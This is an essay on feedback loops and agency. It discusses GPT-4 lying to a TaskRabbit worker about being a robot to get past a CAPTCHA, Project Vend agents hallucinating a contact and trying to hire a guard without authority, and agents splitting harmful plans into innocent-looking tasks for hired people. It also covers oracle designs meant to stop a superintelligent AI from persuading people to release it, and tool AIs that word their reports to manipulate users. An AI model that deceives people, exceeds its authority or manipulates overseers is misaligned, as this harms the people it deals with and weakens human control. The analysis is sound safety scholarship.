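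### GPT-4 and the hired worker

In a well-known 2023 test of GPT-4, people took part at two points in the loop. ARC Evals, which later became METR, was investigating whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself. A published excerpt described the model using TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to get a worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The fuller transcript in ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* shows who did what.

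| Step | Who took it |
| --- | --- |
| Decided that the model should hire someone to open an account with 2Captcha, which solves CAPTCHAs for a fee | The researchers, in the prompt |
| Wrote the job description, offered $20 and picked a worker | The model |
| Typed, clicked and described each web page in text | A researcher, by hand |
| Opened the account | The worker |
| Had the idea of asking the worker to solve the CAPTCHA on the login page | The researcher |
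| Wrote that request and sent a picture of the puzzle | The model, through the researcher |
| Solved two puzzles | The worker |
| Denied being a robot and gave poor eyesight as the reason for needing help | The model, through the researcher |

The researcher did the browsing because ARC Evals had not yet built a browsing tool. For most of the run, this was arrangement C with a website in place of the file. But at the login page, the model produced a plan to delegate the CAPTCHA to another copy of itself, which would have been no better at reading images. The researcher replaced the plan with a sentence pointing out that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs, and the rest of the run depended on that sentence. By the test of what happens to bad output, the researcher was acting as a controller at that step.

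ARC Evals explains that it allowed such help with apparently minor obstacles to explore abilities just beyond what models could do at the time. That was reasonable, but it makes the run weak evidence of what the model could do alone. The prompt had told the model to hire a person, but the model did manage the exchange with the worker, including a lie that nobody had asked for.

The worker did more than relay the model's output, because somebody had to look at the pictures. The worker also asked, apparently half joking, whether the customer was a robot. The model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. After reading the excuse, the worker solved the second puzzle. Nobody knows whether an honest answer would have ended the job, but the question suggests that the answer mattered to the worker, and the lie withheld information they needed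 to decide whether to continue. Even people who are willing to refuse bad requests have to recognise them first.

### Restocking a shop and stopping an onion deal

For about a month in 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the shop as a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The model was prompted to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on the company's messaging system. It could request physical work, at an hourly rate, from employees of Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project.

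These employees acted almost as relays when restocking the shelves, since the model decided when to restock and they came to the office and did it. They would also answer the model's questions free of charge. When the model referred to a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, an employee pointed out that no such person existed. The correction reached the model's context but did not settle the matter, because the model then wrote about finding another restocking service.

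In the second phase, which Anthropic reported in December 2025, the shop ran on newer versions of Claude, and a second AI agent acted as its chief executive. People still delivered the goods and stacked the shelves. But the model could not pay for anything by itself, so it had to check with a person before every purchase. That person could stop a bad order, as a controller would.

Other staff worked more like advisers. An engineer proposed that the shop agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions it would buy in January, and both AI agents were ready to go ahead. Another employee then told them about a 1958 American law that bans trading in onion futures, and the agent acting as chief executive cancelled the plan. This reversed the usual roles, since a person gave advice and a model decided what to do about it. Another time, the shopkeeping agent tried to recruit an employee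 as a security guard at $10 an hour. It dropped the idea when someone pointed out that it had no authority to hire and that the pay was below California's minimum wage.

Advice did not solve every problem. After a dubious vote over the chief executive's name, the shopkeeping agent announced that an employee called Mihir had won the job itself, and the people overseeing the project had to give control back to the agent they had chosen. The shop therefore had people who carried out decisions, people who influenced them and people who overruled them. The loop criterion would place all these people in the same agent, but anyone judging how well the model ran the shop has to tell them apart.

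### Services that let AI agents hire people

Project Vend supplied the people who did the physical work, but an AI agent can now look for its own. RentAHuman, an online marketplace launched on 1 February 2026, lets AI agents hire people to make deliveries, take photographs or attend events, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (2026). People list their skills and hourly rates, and receive payment in cryptocurrency after the job. According to heise online's *Rent a human*, an agent can search the profiles by skill or location and message someone, or publish a task with a budget and wait for applications. By the site's own count, more than 500,000 people have registered. RentAHuman's profile at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, lists trials including a laundromat managed by an AI system.

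A worker on such a site receives the target from the listing but can decide not to apply. Who set the target is harder to determine. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined 303 of the site's listings and found that 99 of them, or 32.7%, had come through the channels that programs use. heise online also reports that people write some of the requests themselves. Even among the 99, a program may have posted a task on a person's instructions, so the channel doesn't necessarily show which person or system wanted the job done.

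Mehta and Deshkumar sorted the abusive listings into six kinds, including credential fraud and impersonation. A worker asked to pose as somebody else can see that something is wrong, but this is much harder to see when an agent splits a bad plan into harmless-looking tasks. One person photographs the entrance to a building, another asks at reception when the office closes, and a third delivers a parcel. Each might refuse if they knew the whole plan, but none of them does, so all three work as relays.

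### A reviewer who says no

An independent judge is at the other extreme from Huang. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an open-source maintainer who refused to approve malicious code from an AI agent during the institute's test runs in July 2026. A maintainer looks after a shared software project and decides which changes to accept. Maintainers are supposed to reject bad output, they judge it by the project's standards rather than the submitter's, and they can reply as fully or as briefly as they like.

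People who reject an agent's work are a serious problem for the loop criterion, because a refusal is also feedback. If an agent submits a change to a software project, reads the maintainer's objection and submits a different change, the loop is closed. The loop needs the maintainer's reply, so the criterion makes the maintainer part of the agent whose work they have just rejected. A defender could say that the maintainer is in the loop but works against its target, as a hill works against a car's cruise control. That distinction is sensible, but it depends on whose target the maintainer serves, which can't be determined from the loop alone.

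### When a reviewer works as a relay

*The Cartesian Cut* questions whether a company keeps a person in control by requiring them to approve everything a model produces. It treats systems that only give advice as an extension of human control, but warns that they can still gain some control by influencing people's beliefs, priorities and sense of their options. It also warns that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, can leave people as controllers in name only. The paper presents these as risks and gives no figures for how often reviewers follow wrong advice.

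The number of bad fixes a reviewer lets through doesn't show whether the reviewer is judging them. As an invented example, suppose a model writes 100 fixes, 80 good and 20 bad, and four reviewers each go through the whole set.

| Reviewer | Approves good fixes | Approves bad fixes | Bad fixes applied | Good fixes lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 20 | 0 |
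| Skims | 95% | 90% | 18 | 4 |
| Checks carefully | 95% | 10% | 2 | 4 |
| Rejects nine in ten at random | 10% | 10% | 2 | 72 |

The reviewer who skims rejects six fixes and may feel fairly strict, but the company's software ends up almost as faulty as it would with no review. The reviewer who rejects at random lets through as few bad fixes as the careful one, but does so without regard to their quality, and so is more like an unreliable relay than a controller. The important measure is the gap between the two approval rates, which is 85 percentage points for the careful reviewer, 5 for the one who skims and zero for the other two.

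An experimenter therefore has to plant both good and bad fixes without telling the reviewers which are which. A comparison group that writes the function without a model also helps, because people make mistakes on their own. If 30% of programmers working alone treat 1900 as a leap year, and 45% do so after reading a fix with that error, the faulty fix accounts for 15 of the 45 percentage points. Attributing all 45 to blind trust in the model would triple its apparent influence.

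Planting errors works only when the experimenter knows the right answer. When a model's output is better than the reviewer's own judgment, the reviewer may take it for a mistake, as AlphaGo's 37th move illustrates. The British Go Association reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said professional commentators kept changing their minds about who was winning that game, while the confidence of AlphaGo's own estimate rose steadily. AlphaGo won. If the rules had let a strong player veto apparent mistakes, that move would have been an obvious candidate.

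It can be reasonable to approve output one doesn't understand if the system has a good enough record. Even then, the person acts as a relay for that decision. They may still control something broader, such as whether to keep using the system, but only if they learn how the approved output turned out. The date function is an easier case than Go because a reviewer can count the days on a calendar, whether or not they trust the model.

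People can also lose the ability to check a model's output. Noller discusses the psychologist Jesper Aagaard's criticism that writers on extended cognition tend to assume that people and their technologies work in harmony, and overlook harms such as losing skills by relying too much on automation. An engineer who has approved fixes for two years without writing any may no longer notice a duplicated leap day. If so, the engineer has gone from controller to relay under the same job description.

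### Delay, fatigue and selective reporting

People are slower than harnesses, which matters when the thing they report on changes before the model acts on the report. In the TaskRabbit run, the model asked for help with the first puzzle at 7:54 p.m. and had the answer at 8:08. The answer to the second puzzle came faster, at 8:14. But before using it, the model gave the worker a five-star review and a 10% tip, and by the time it returned to the login page, the puzzle had expired. ARC Evals thinks the delay from having a human in the loop was a plausible cause, though the review and tip also took time. The researcher didn't want to trouble the worker again and ended the run.

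Fatigue weakens the feedback loop. A reviewer may catch 18 out of 20 bad fixes in the morning and only 6 out of 20 by late afternoon, even though the procedure hasn't changed. The company could detect this decline by planting a few bad fixes at different hours. If it planted them only in the morning, it would overestimate how many the reviewer catches over the whole day.

People can also grow tired of causing trouble, which makes a system look better than it is. Anthropic's employees had spent months trying to talk the shop's model into discounts. In the second phase, the model gave fewer unwise ones. Anthropic credits better prompts but adds that customers had begun to tire of pressing for deals. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from weaker disturbances rather than from the model resisting them better. When employees' attempts to trick the model slowed, Anthropic gave reporters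 at the Wall Street Journal a turn. In Powers's experiments, a computer program produced the disturbance, so boredom could not weaken it.

Selective reporting affects the loop even if everyone is prompt and alert. In arrangement C, suppose the model misspells a variable name and the person helpfully corrects it without mentioning it. The test passes, and the model's context now contains faulty code followed by a pass. If the next function uses the same variable, nothing in the context shows that the spelling was wrong. The researcher in the TaskRabbit run was similarly "fairly forgiving" when the model's browsing commands were ambiguous, so the model may have received working pages where a program would have returned an error.

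An omission can also be deliberate. Andon Labs supplied both the labour and the goods for the first version of the shop, and Anthropic did not make this apparent to the model. The model therefore had no reason to connect messages from its wholesaler with messages from the people who restocked the fridge, although both came from the same company.

When an agent hires a stranger, the worker's report may be the agent's only sensor. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026) examines what proof RentAHuman's listings require from workers. If an agent pays for any photograph of a parcel on a doorstep, its feedback loop controls the photographs it receives rather than the deliveries. An honest worker will deliver the parcel to get the picture, but a dishonest one may leave it there just long enough to photograph it.

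### Who answers for the result

An objection to the loop criterion is that, by making people components of an agent, it hides the fact that each of them could have acted differently and may have to answer for what they did. Suppose the model in arrangement C writes a command that deletes the company's customer records, and the person pastes it in. "I was only the relay" is a poor defence for that person. The company's defence is no better if it uses the person's role to shift the blame, as it might by pointing to them as proof that a human was in control.

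A person's causal role and their responsibility are separate questions. Two couriers may each deliver a parcel of poison, one knowing what is inside and the other not. They play the same causal role, but only the one who knew has done something terrible. Conversely, a manager who orders a trainee to paste in all the model's fixes without reading them is outside the feedback loop, but bears much of the blame if records are lost.

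An AI agent can evidently do most of the work of hiring, while the legal duties of an employer stay with the company. At Andon Market, a shop that Andon Labs opened in San Francisco, an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers. Fortune (2026) reports that their formal employer is Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay and gives them full legal protection. In the company's café, an agent advertised for a barista, screened applicants, interviewed them by telephone and made the offers.

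Philosophers disagree about how to divide responsibility in such cases. According to Noller, Luciano Floridi assigns responsibility to the people who design and use an AI system, but allows that the system can have accountability, a more limited status, within a restricted area of operation. Noller thinks that if AI systems help determine which actions people can take, responsibility has to concern the human and the AI together, and locates it in their patterns of interaction rather than in the machine.

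This is a good reason to ask how a reviewer's job was arranged. Someone with ten seconds for each fix can do little more than relay it, and whoever set the pace should answer for that. The objection would be right if responsibility belonged only to the pattern, because a pattern can't apologise to a customer or pay for lost records. But Noller's argument doesn't require that. The company can be responsible for how the job was arranged, and the reviewer can still be responsible for what they did within it.

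Causal role and responsibility are partly related, though. When people assign blame, they also consider the facts that distinguish a relay from a controller, such as what the person knew and whether they were free to refuse. The TaskRabbit worker helped a program past a barrier meant to keep programs out, but had asked whether the client was a robot and been lied to. A trainee ordered not to read the fixes and an engineer who didn't bother to read them play the same part in the loop, but their manager would be right to treat them differently.

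## Thermostats, one-shot plans and systems with feedback removed

If anything that closes a feedback loop is an agent, then thermostats, trees and markets are all agents. When a late frost ruins part of the apple crop, the price rises, some shoppers buy pears instead, growers sell more of their stored apples, and the shortage shrinks. The market also passes a rough version of Powers's disturbance test, because these responses keep the shortage smaller than the frost alone would have made it.

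A defender of the loop criterion can accept this and add that agency has degrees, much as Chai and Railton do when they rank the light switch near the bottom. The defender then needs a scale, and how well a loop works is the wrong thing to measure. A good thermostat keeps a room within half a degree of its setting all winter, while someone trying to give up smoking may fail for years, yet the smoker is surely more of an agent. A better measure is the variety of surroundings in which a system reaches its target, which matters in Flint's account. It still gives an odd ranking, since *Feedback is central to agency* rates the adaptive behaviour of trees above that of any machine people have built. Ranking a coding agent above an oak requires another dimension, such as planning. Degrees also don't help with the boundary, because even a very slight agent has to end somewhere, and the criterion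 still makes the room part of the thermostat.

The defender can also reply that a closed loop is necessary for agency but not sufficient, and must then name the missing condition. Earlier sections described several candidates, including expectations that can turn out wrong, goals that arise inside the system, and self-maintenance. All of them exclude the thermostat, but they give different results for the oak, which maintains itself and presumably expects nothing. Whichever condition the defender chooses then mostly determines what counts as an agent. The defender also has to show that a closed loop is necessary, and arrangement A, in which a model writes a fix and no result comes back, makes that difficult.

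### Large effects without feedback

Suppose a company asks a model for a script to correct the dates on 40,000 old invoices. The model writes it in one reply, somebody runs it, and nobody returns to the conversation. If the script counts leap days twice, thousands of customers may get the wrong bill. By the loop criterion, the model was not an agent, because no effect of the script reached it.

The defender can rightly point out that a landslide has large effects without being an agent. But a working script, unlike a landslide, is suited to a purpose. An output can fit its purpose this well without feedback during the run because the feedback either happens inside the product or happened before the run.

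If the script checks each invoice after changing it and restores the old date when the totals don't match, the running script forms a closed feedback loop with the records. The model wrote the rule but has no part in the loop, like an engineer who designed a thermostat. A written plan can also respond to feedback if it has branches, such as "if the test returns 3, subtract a day, and if it returns 1, add one". A plan with a separate instruction for every possible history soon becomes unmanageable, because ten pass-or-fail checks have 1,024 possible sets of results. A program can cover them all with one rule, but it responds only to what its writer thought to measure. If some invoices use the American order of month and day and the script doesn't check for this, it will damage them and not correct the errors.

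The past feedback comes from training. A model trained by reinforcement learning has had many earlier attempts scored, so its first fix for this file may follow thousands of similar ones. The loop criterion can include that feedback only if it covers a span of months, and the agent then includes the developer's training process, as it did when retraining was the slow loop.

One-shot plans may matter less than this suggests, because complex plans usually fail without feedback loops, according to Karnofsky (2012) in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of an organisation that studied the risks of advanced AI. He was arguing against releasing an all-powerful AI on the strength of an untested theory. His point applies to plans with many interdependent steps, so it is less reassuring about a one-step script that deletes customer records.

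### Whether a system would have acted differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a different definition of agency, which does not require feedback during the run. It counts a system as an agent if the system would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, when those actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably set a different one if it learned that its customers cared more about price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

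Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Now suppose experimenters make the ice so bad that the mouse slips to the wrong side three times in four, and they let it learn this over many trials. The two figures change places, and a mouse that wants cheese starts choosing left. A clockwork mouse that always goes right would have done just as well on the original ice, but it would keep going right.

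The experimenters can also test what the mouse wants by making the cheese equally easy to get from either square. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, this would indicate that it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese. Powers's test for a controlled variable has a similar purpose, but it disturbs the quantity itself, while this method changes how actions affect that quantity.

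A thermostat fails the test because, if somebody replaced its heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on in a cold room. But the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They likewise count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because the policy no longer adapts once training ends.

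The table compares this definition with the loop criterion. The rows for the timer and arrangement A extend the reasoning to cases that *Discovering Agents* doesn't discuss.

| System | In a closed loop during use? | Would it adapt by itself to different effects? | Would it have been different if its makers had known? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Yes |
| Boiler on a timer | No | No | Yes |
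| Rock that happens to block a pipe | No | No | Nobody made it for the pipe |
| Trained game-playing program with fixed parameters | Yes | Generally not | Yes |
| Language model in arrangement A | No | Yes, if the context describes the change | Yes |

If the makers are included, the timer is also part of an agent, because whoever set it to two hours would have chosen three for a weaker boiler. The definition therefore doesn't separate open loops from closed ones.

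For arrangement A, the answer depends on what the model is told. Kenton and colleagues regard people as clear cases of agents partly because it is easy to tell a person that the consequences of an action have changed, and it is just as easy to tell a language model. Suppose the company's payroll system adds a day to whatever the date function returns. If the request mentions this, the model will probably write a function that returns one day fewer. It can do so with fixed parameters because the information is in its context. An experimenter could then add that the payroll system no longer uses this function. If the model is responding to the effect and not just to the word "payroll", the adjustment should disappear from the fix.

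If it does, the model passes this test of agency even though its loop through the company's software is open. The loop criterion requires the effects of one output to reach a later one, so a single output can never meet it. Kenton and colleagues ask whether an output depends on what its effects would be, and a single output can meet that test. Their definition therefore handles the one-shot plan better, and it also explains why the thermostat seems a poor example of an agent.

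The method doesn't settle where an agent ends, however, because it starts from a list of variables that somebody has chosen. Kenton and colleagues accept that this choice can affect which agents it finds. In one of their examples, a program called an actor chooses actions on the advice of another program, the critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. The method finds two agents in a detailed description of this system, one that follows advice and one that tries to give accurate advice, but it finds a single agent that pursues reward in a coarser description. The method also fails when a person and a robot share exactly the same goal, because it assigns all their decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues treat that as an error to be fixed in later work. The loop criterion similarly merges the person and the model in arrangement C, though for a different reason.

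### An answer scored only when nobody reads it

Some designers break a feedback loop on purpose to make a system safer, but this can be harder than it looks. A system that recommends videos might learn to nudge people towards extreme views, because people with extreme views click more predictably. Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding such a system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user as they were at the start, so that changing the user's opinions would not increase its reward. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers commonly build a user model from records of past clicks. If people started reacting differently to recommendations, those records would change, followed by the predictions and then the recommendations, which would restore the feedback loop.

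The counterfactual oracle is a more thorough attempt. An oracle, in this literature, is an AI that can only answer questions, though its answers can still affect the world. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) design the counterfactual oracle for the worst case, in which it is extremely intelligent, escaping its confinement would bring it the highest possible reward, and at least one answer would get people to release it.

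1. People ask about a number that a machine can check later, such as a company's profit in three months, and the oracle gives a prediction.
2. A random draw decides whether to erase the answer. The chance of erasure is small.
3. If the draw erases the answer, nobody ever sees it. An automated system waits for the real figure and rewards the oracle according to how close it was.
4. Otherwise, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the answer.

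Write *F* for the true figure, *o* for the oracle's answer and *I* for a variable that is 1 if the answer is erased and 0 if it isn't. The reward is

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *S* is a scoring rule that gives the highest average score to an honest estimate. Minus the squared error, −(*F* − *o*)², is one such rule. The oracle does best by giving the average value that *F* would have if nobody saw the answer. An answer that talks people into releasing it earns nothing, because by the time anyone reads it, the oracle has already shut down with its zero.

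Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When nobody saw the prediction, the companies made between 0 and 25. When people saw it, investors and customers reacted, and each company's profit became 70% of its original figure plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a public prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero on the predictions nobody read, but not on the ones people read. An oracle scored on published predictions could have been exactly right by predicting 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The company would then have made 75% more than with no prediction.

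It can be an advantage for an oracle's prediction to be wrong about what happens once it is published. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. If an oracle warns of a flood and the town builds a wall that stops it, scoring the warning against what then happened would penalize a useful prediction. The paper also describes a variant that erases answers only in the imagined world the system uses for planning, so nobody has to discard real ones. The accuracy of the answers then presumably depends on how accurate that imagined world is.

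The design prevents an answer from affecting the oracle's score by influencing the people who read it and changing the outcome. Answers still affect the world, because people read nearly all of them and act on them. There is also still a feedback loop through training, in which scores on unread answers change later answers and can improve the predictions. The title of one online post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes this training process well.

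The counterfactual oracle is still an agent by most definitions. Armstrong and O'Rourke model it as a reward maximiser, and it passes the test in *Discovering Agents* because it would adapt to a new scoring rule. But it would not adapt if readers started reacting to its answers differently, so it isn't trying to influence them. The design removes the danger of deliberate manipulation, but it doesn't prevent people from misusing a correct answer, and it depends on an automated scorer that the oracle can't manipulate. It also limits the questions people can ask. To get a useful answer about whether a medical treatment works, for example, they must try the treatment in the cases where the answer is erased.

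A second oracle can restore the feedback that erasing the first oracle's answer was meant to remove. Suppose that whenever the first oracle's answer is erased, its users ask another oracle the same question and read that answer instead. The first oracle would then predict a world in which people act on the second oracle's prediction, but the users wanted it to predict a world in which nobody reads a prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore rule out asking the question again.

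Their other design keeps the feedback but restricts the action. A low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a short list of answers that people believe to be safe, such as yes and no, and its score depends on what happens after they read its choice. A prediction that a share price will rise can still make itself true, because the loop stays closed, but a one-word answer is unlikely to be enough to persuade anyone to release an AI. Splitting a long answer between two such oracles weakens the protection, because two five-bit answers that are safe separately can combine into a dangerous ten-bit message unless people can check and score the first half before asking for the second.

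### Tools and bounded services

Karnofsky had suggested a simpler idea in 2012, building an AI that reports plans but doesn't carry them out. Such a "tool AI" has two instructions, which are to calculate from an existing set of data which action would maximise some quantity, and to summarise that calculation for the user. An agent has the same first instruction, but its second is to execute the action. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the user can ignore. He thought a tool AI would have no reason to trick anyone, because neither of its instructions is to maximise anything in the world.

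Karnofsky's tool AI does not act on its own calculations. It also gets little direct feedback from the world, because its data are mostly fixed, although Karnofsky would allow a few safe ways of collecting more. It can still affect the world and receive feedback through its users. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that this is the whole point of Google Maps, because people only want directions so they can drive somewhere. Drivers become "appendages" of the program. If it sends them all to the same clear road, the road fills up, and the next set of traffic data leads it to send later drivers elsewhere. Over an afternoon, the app and its users form a feedback loop, even though each calculation runs without feedback.

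*Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, a response from the organisation Karnofsky had criticised, focuses on the second instruction. A chess computer that had to explain a move in full would have to list billions of possible sequences of moves, so a tool has to select what to report. If it selects the report by predicting how the user will react, the user's reaction becomes part of what it optimises. In the date example, if the program chooses whichever report gets rid of the complaint at the lowest cost, it might report that the fault can't be repaired, because the user would then give up and the complaint would be gone at no cost.

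A program can choose its words for their effect on the reader without any feedback, because it can predict the reader's reaction instead of observing it. This is a serious objection to judging safety by whether a loop is closed. The objection is less serious for a program like Google Maps, whose display follows a fixed format. The disagreement is therefore about whether a program can explain much more complicated plans without choosing its words in this way.

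The test in *Discovering Agents* can help distinguish a program that only ranks roads from one trained to get drivers home quickly, even though both show a list of routes and leave the driving to the user. Suppose drivers start always taking the second route on the list. The ranking program will keep putting the fastest route first, but the other will learn to put it second because it adapts to how people respond to the list.

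A company may also have reasons to add the direct link between sensing and acting that a tool lacks. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* cites Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process speeds up when only one part gets faster. If a model takes five minutes to write a fix and a person takes five minutes to review it, an instant model would only double the speed. The faster the model gets, the larger the reviewer's share of the delay becomes. *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* adds that most software already acts without a person's approval, such as the software that adjusts a car's fuel mixture.

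*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes bounded services as systems that plan, forecast, check or summarise for people but have no lasting power to act on their own. One example is Scientist AI, a proposal by Bengio and colleagues for a system that explains the world, states how uncertain it is, and can serve as a guardrail for more agentic systems. Like tool AI, a bounded service does not act on the world directly. It remains part of a feedback loop by design, because the person who acts on a forecast sees the result and brings it to the next request. The aim is to keep the loop closed, with the person in control of it.

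A service can have considerable influence on events without its own actuator. Suppose one model writes fixes and keeps revising them until a second model, which can't edit files, approves. The second model's standards then determine what ends up in the repository. Preventing it from editing files avoids some accidents, but its bad judgement can still affect the code. *The Cartesian Cut* also warns that systematically biased advice can do large-scale harm, even when it comes from a system that can't act.

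Tool AI and bounded services both remove agency from the model in a limited sense, since it can't carry out or correct its own plans by itself, but the model and user together still have agency. Harmful advice remains a danger, but both designs reduce the danger of unreviewed actions, as long as reviewers don't come to rely on the advice so heavily that they stop checking it.

### Classifying systems and tracing pathways

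The loop criterion is a poor way to classify systems as tools or agents in debates about AI safety. Suppose a regulator requires strict safeguards for any AI in a closed loop and exempts the rest as tools. The rule would cover a learning thermostat, but not a model that writes a complete, self-copying computer virus in one reply. A model's status would also change whenever a user pasted in a test result. A counterfactual oracle would be covered because of its training loop, even though it is designed to avoid manipulating people. A closed loop may be a useful first sign that a system can keep acting without review, but it is a property of the setup rather than the model. Calling a system a tool or an agent also doesn't indicate how much harm the model or the setup could do.

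The criterion is much more useful for finding the pathways that let a system correct its course. For example, someone with one guess at a four-digit code has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. If the lock clicks whenever a digit is right, they can find the code in at most 40 guesses by trying up to ten digits in each position. Removing the click makes the lock far safer, whether or not the guesser counts as an agent.

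For arrangement B, a safety team could list each way the effects of a fix might return to the model. The obvious one is the test's message, but the model might also read the altered file in a later run, find its fix in a web search, or receive a summary from the harness's memory. The team can then decide which of these to cut, slow down or monitor. Cutting only the test's message might achieve very little if the model can still read the test's log file.

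A list of this kind covers only the pathways that somebody has thought of. OpenAI's list for its cybersecurity test in July 2026 would probably not have included the unauthorised message board. Running the causal test for a closed loop on a sealed copy of the system can reveal some of the missing pathways. If changing one output still affects a later one after the team has supposedly cut every return path, the team missed one.

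Even a complete list of return paths doesn't cover every danger. If the lock allows unlimited attempts, a program can try all 10,000 codes in order without needing to detect a click. A good enough prediction of the user can replace feedback from them, as in the report that persuaded someone to give up on a repair. A single output can also be enough to cause harm. If a model writes a script that deletes customer records, removing feedback to the model won't protect them. Somebody has to read the script before it runs, or keep a copy of the records where the script can't reach it.
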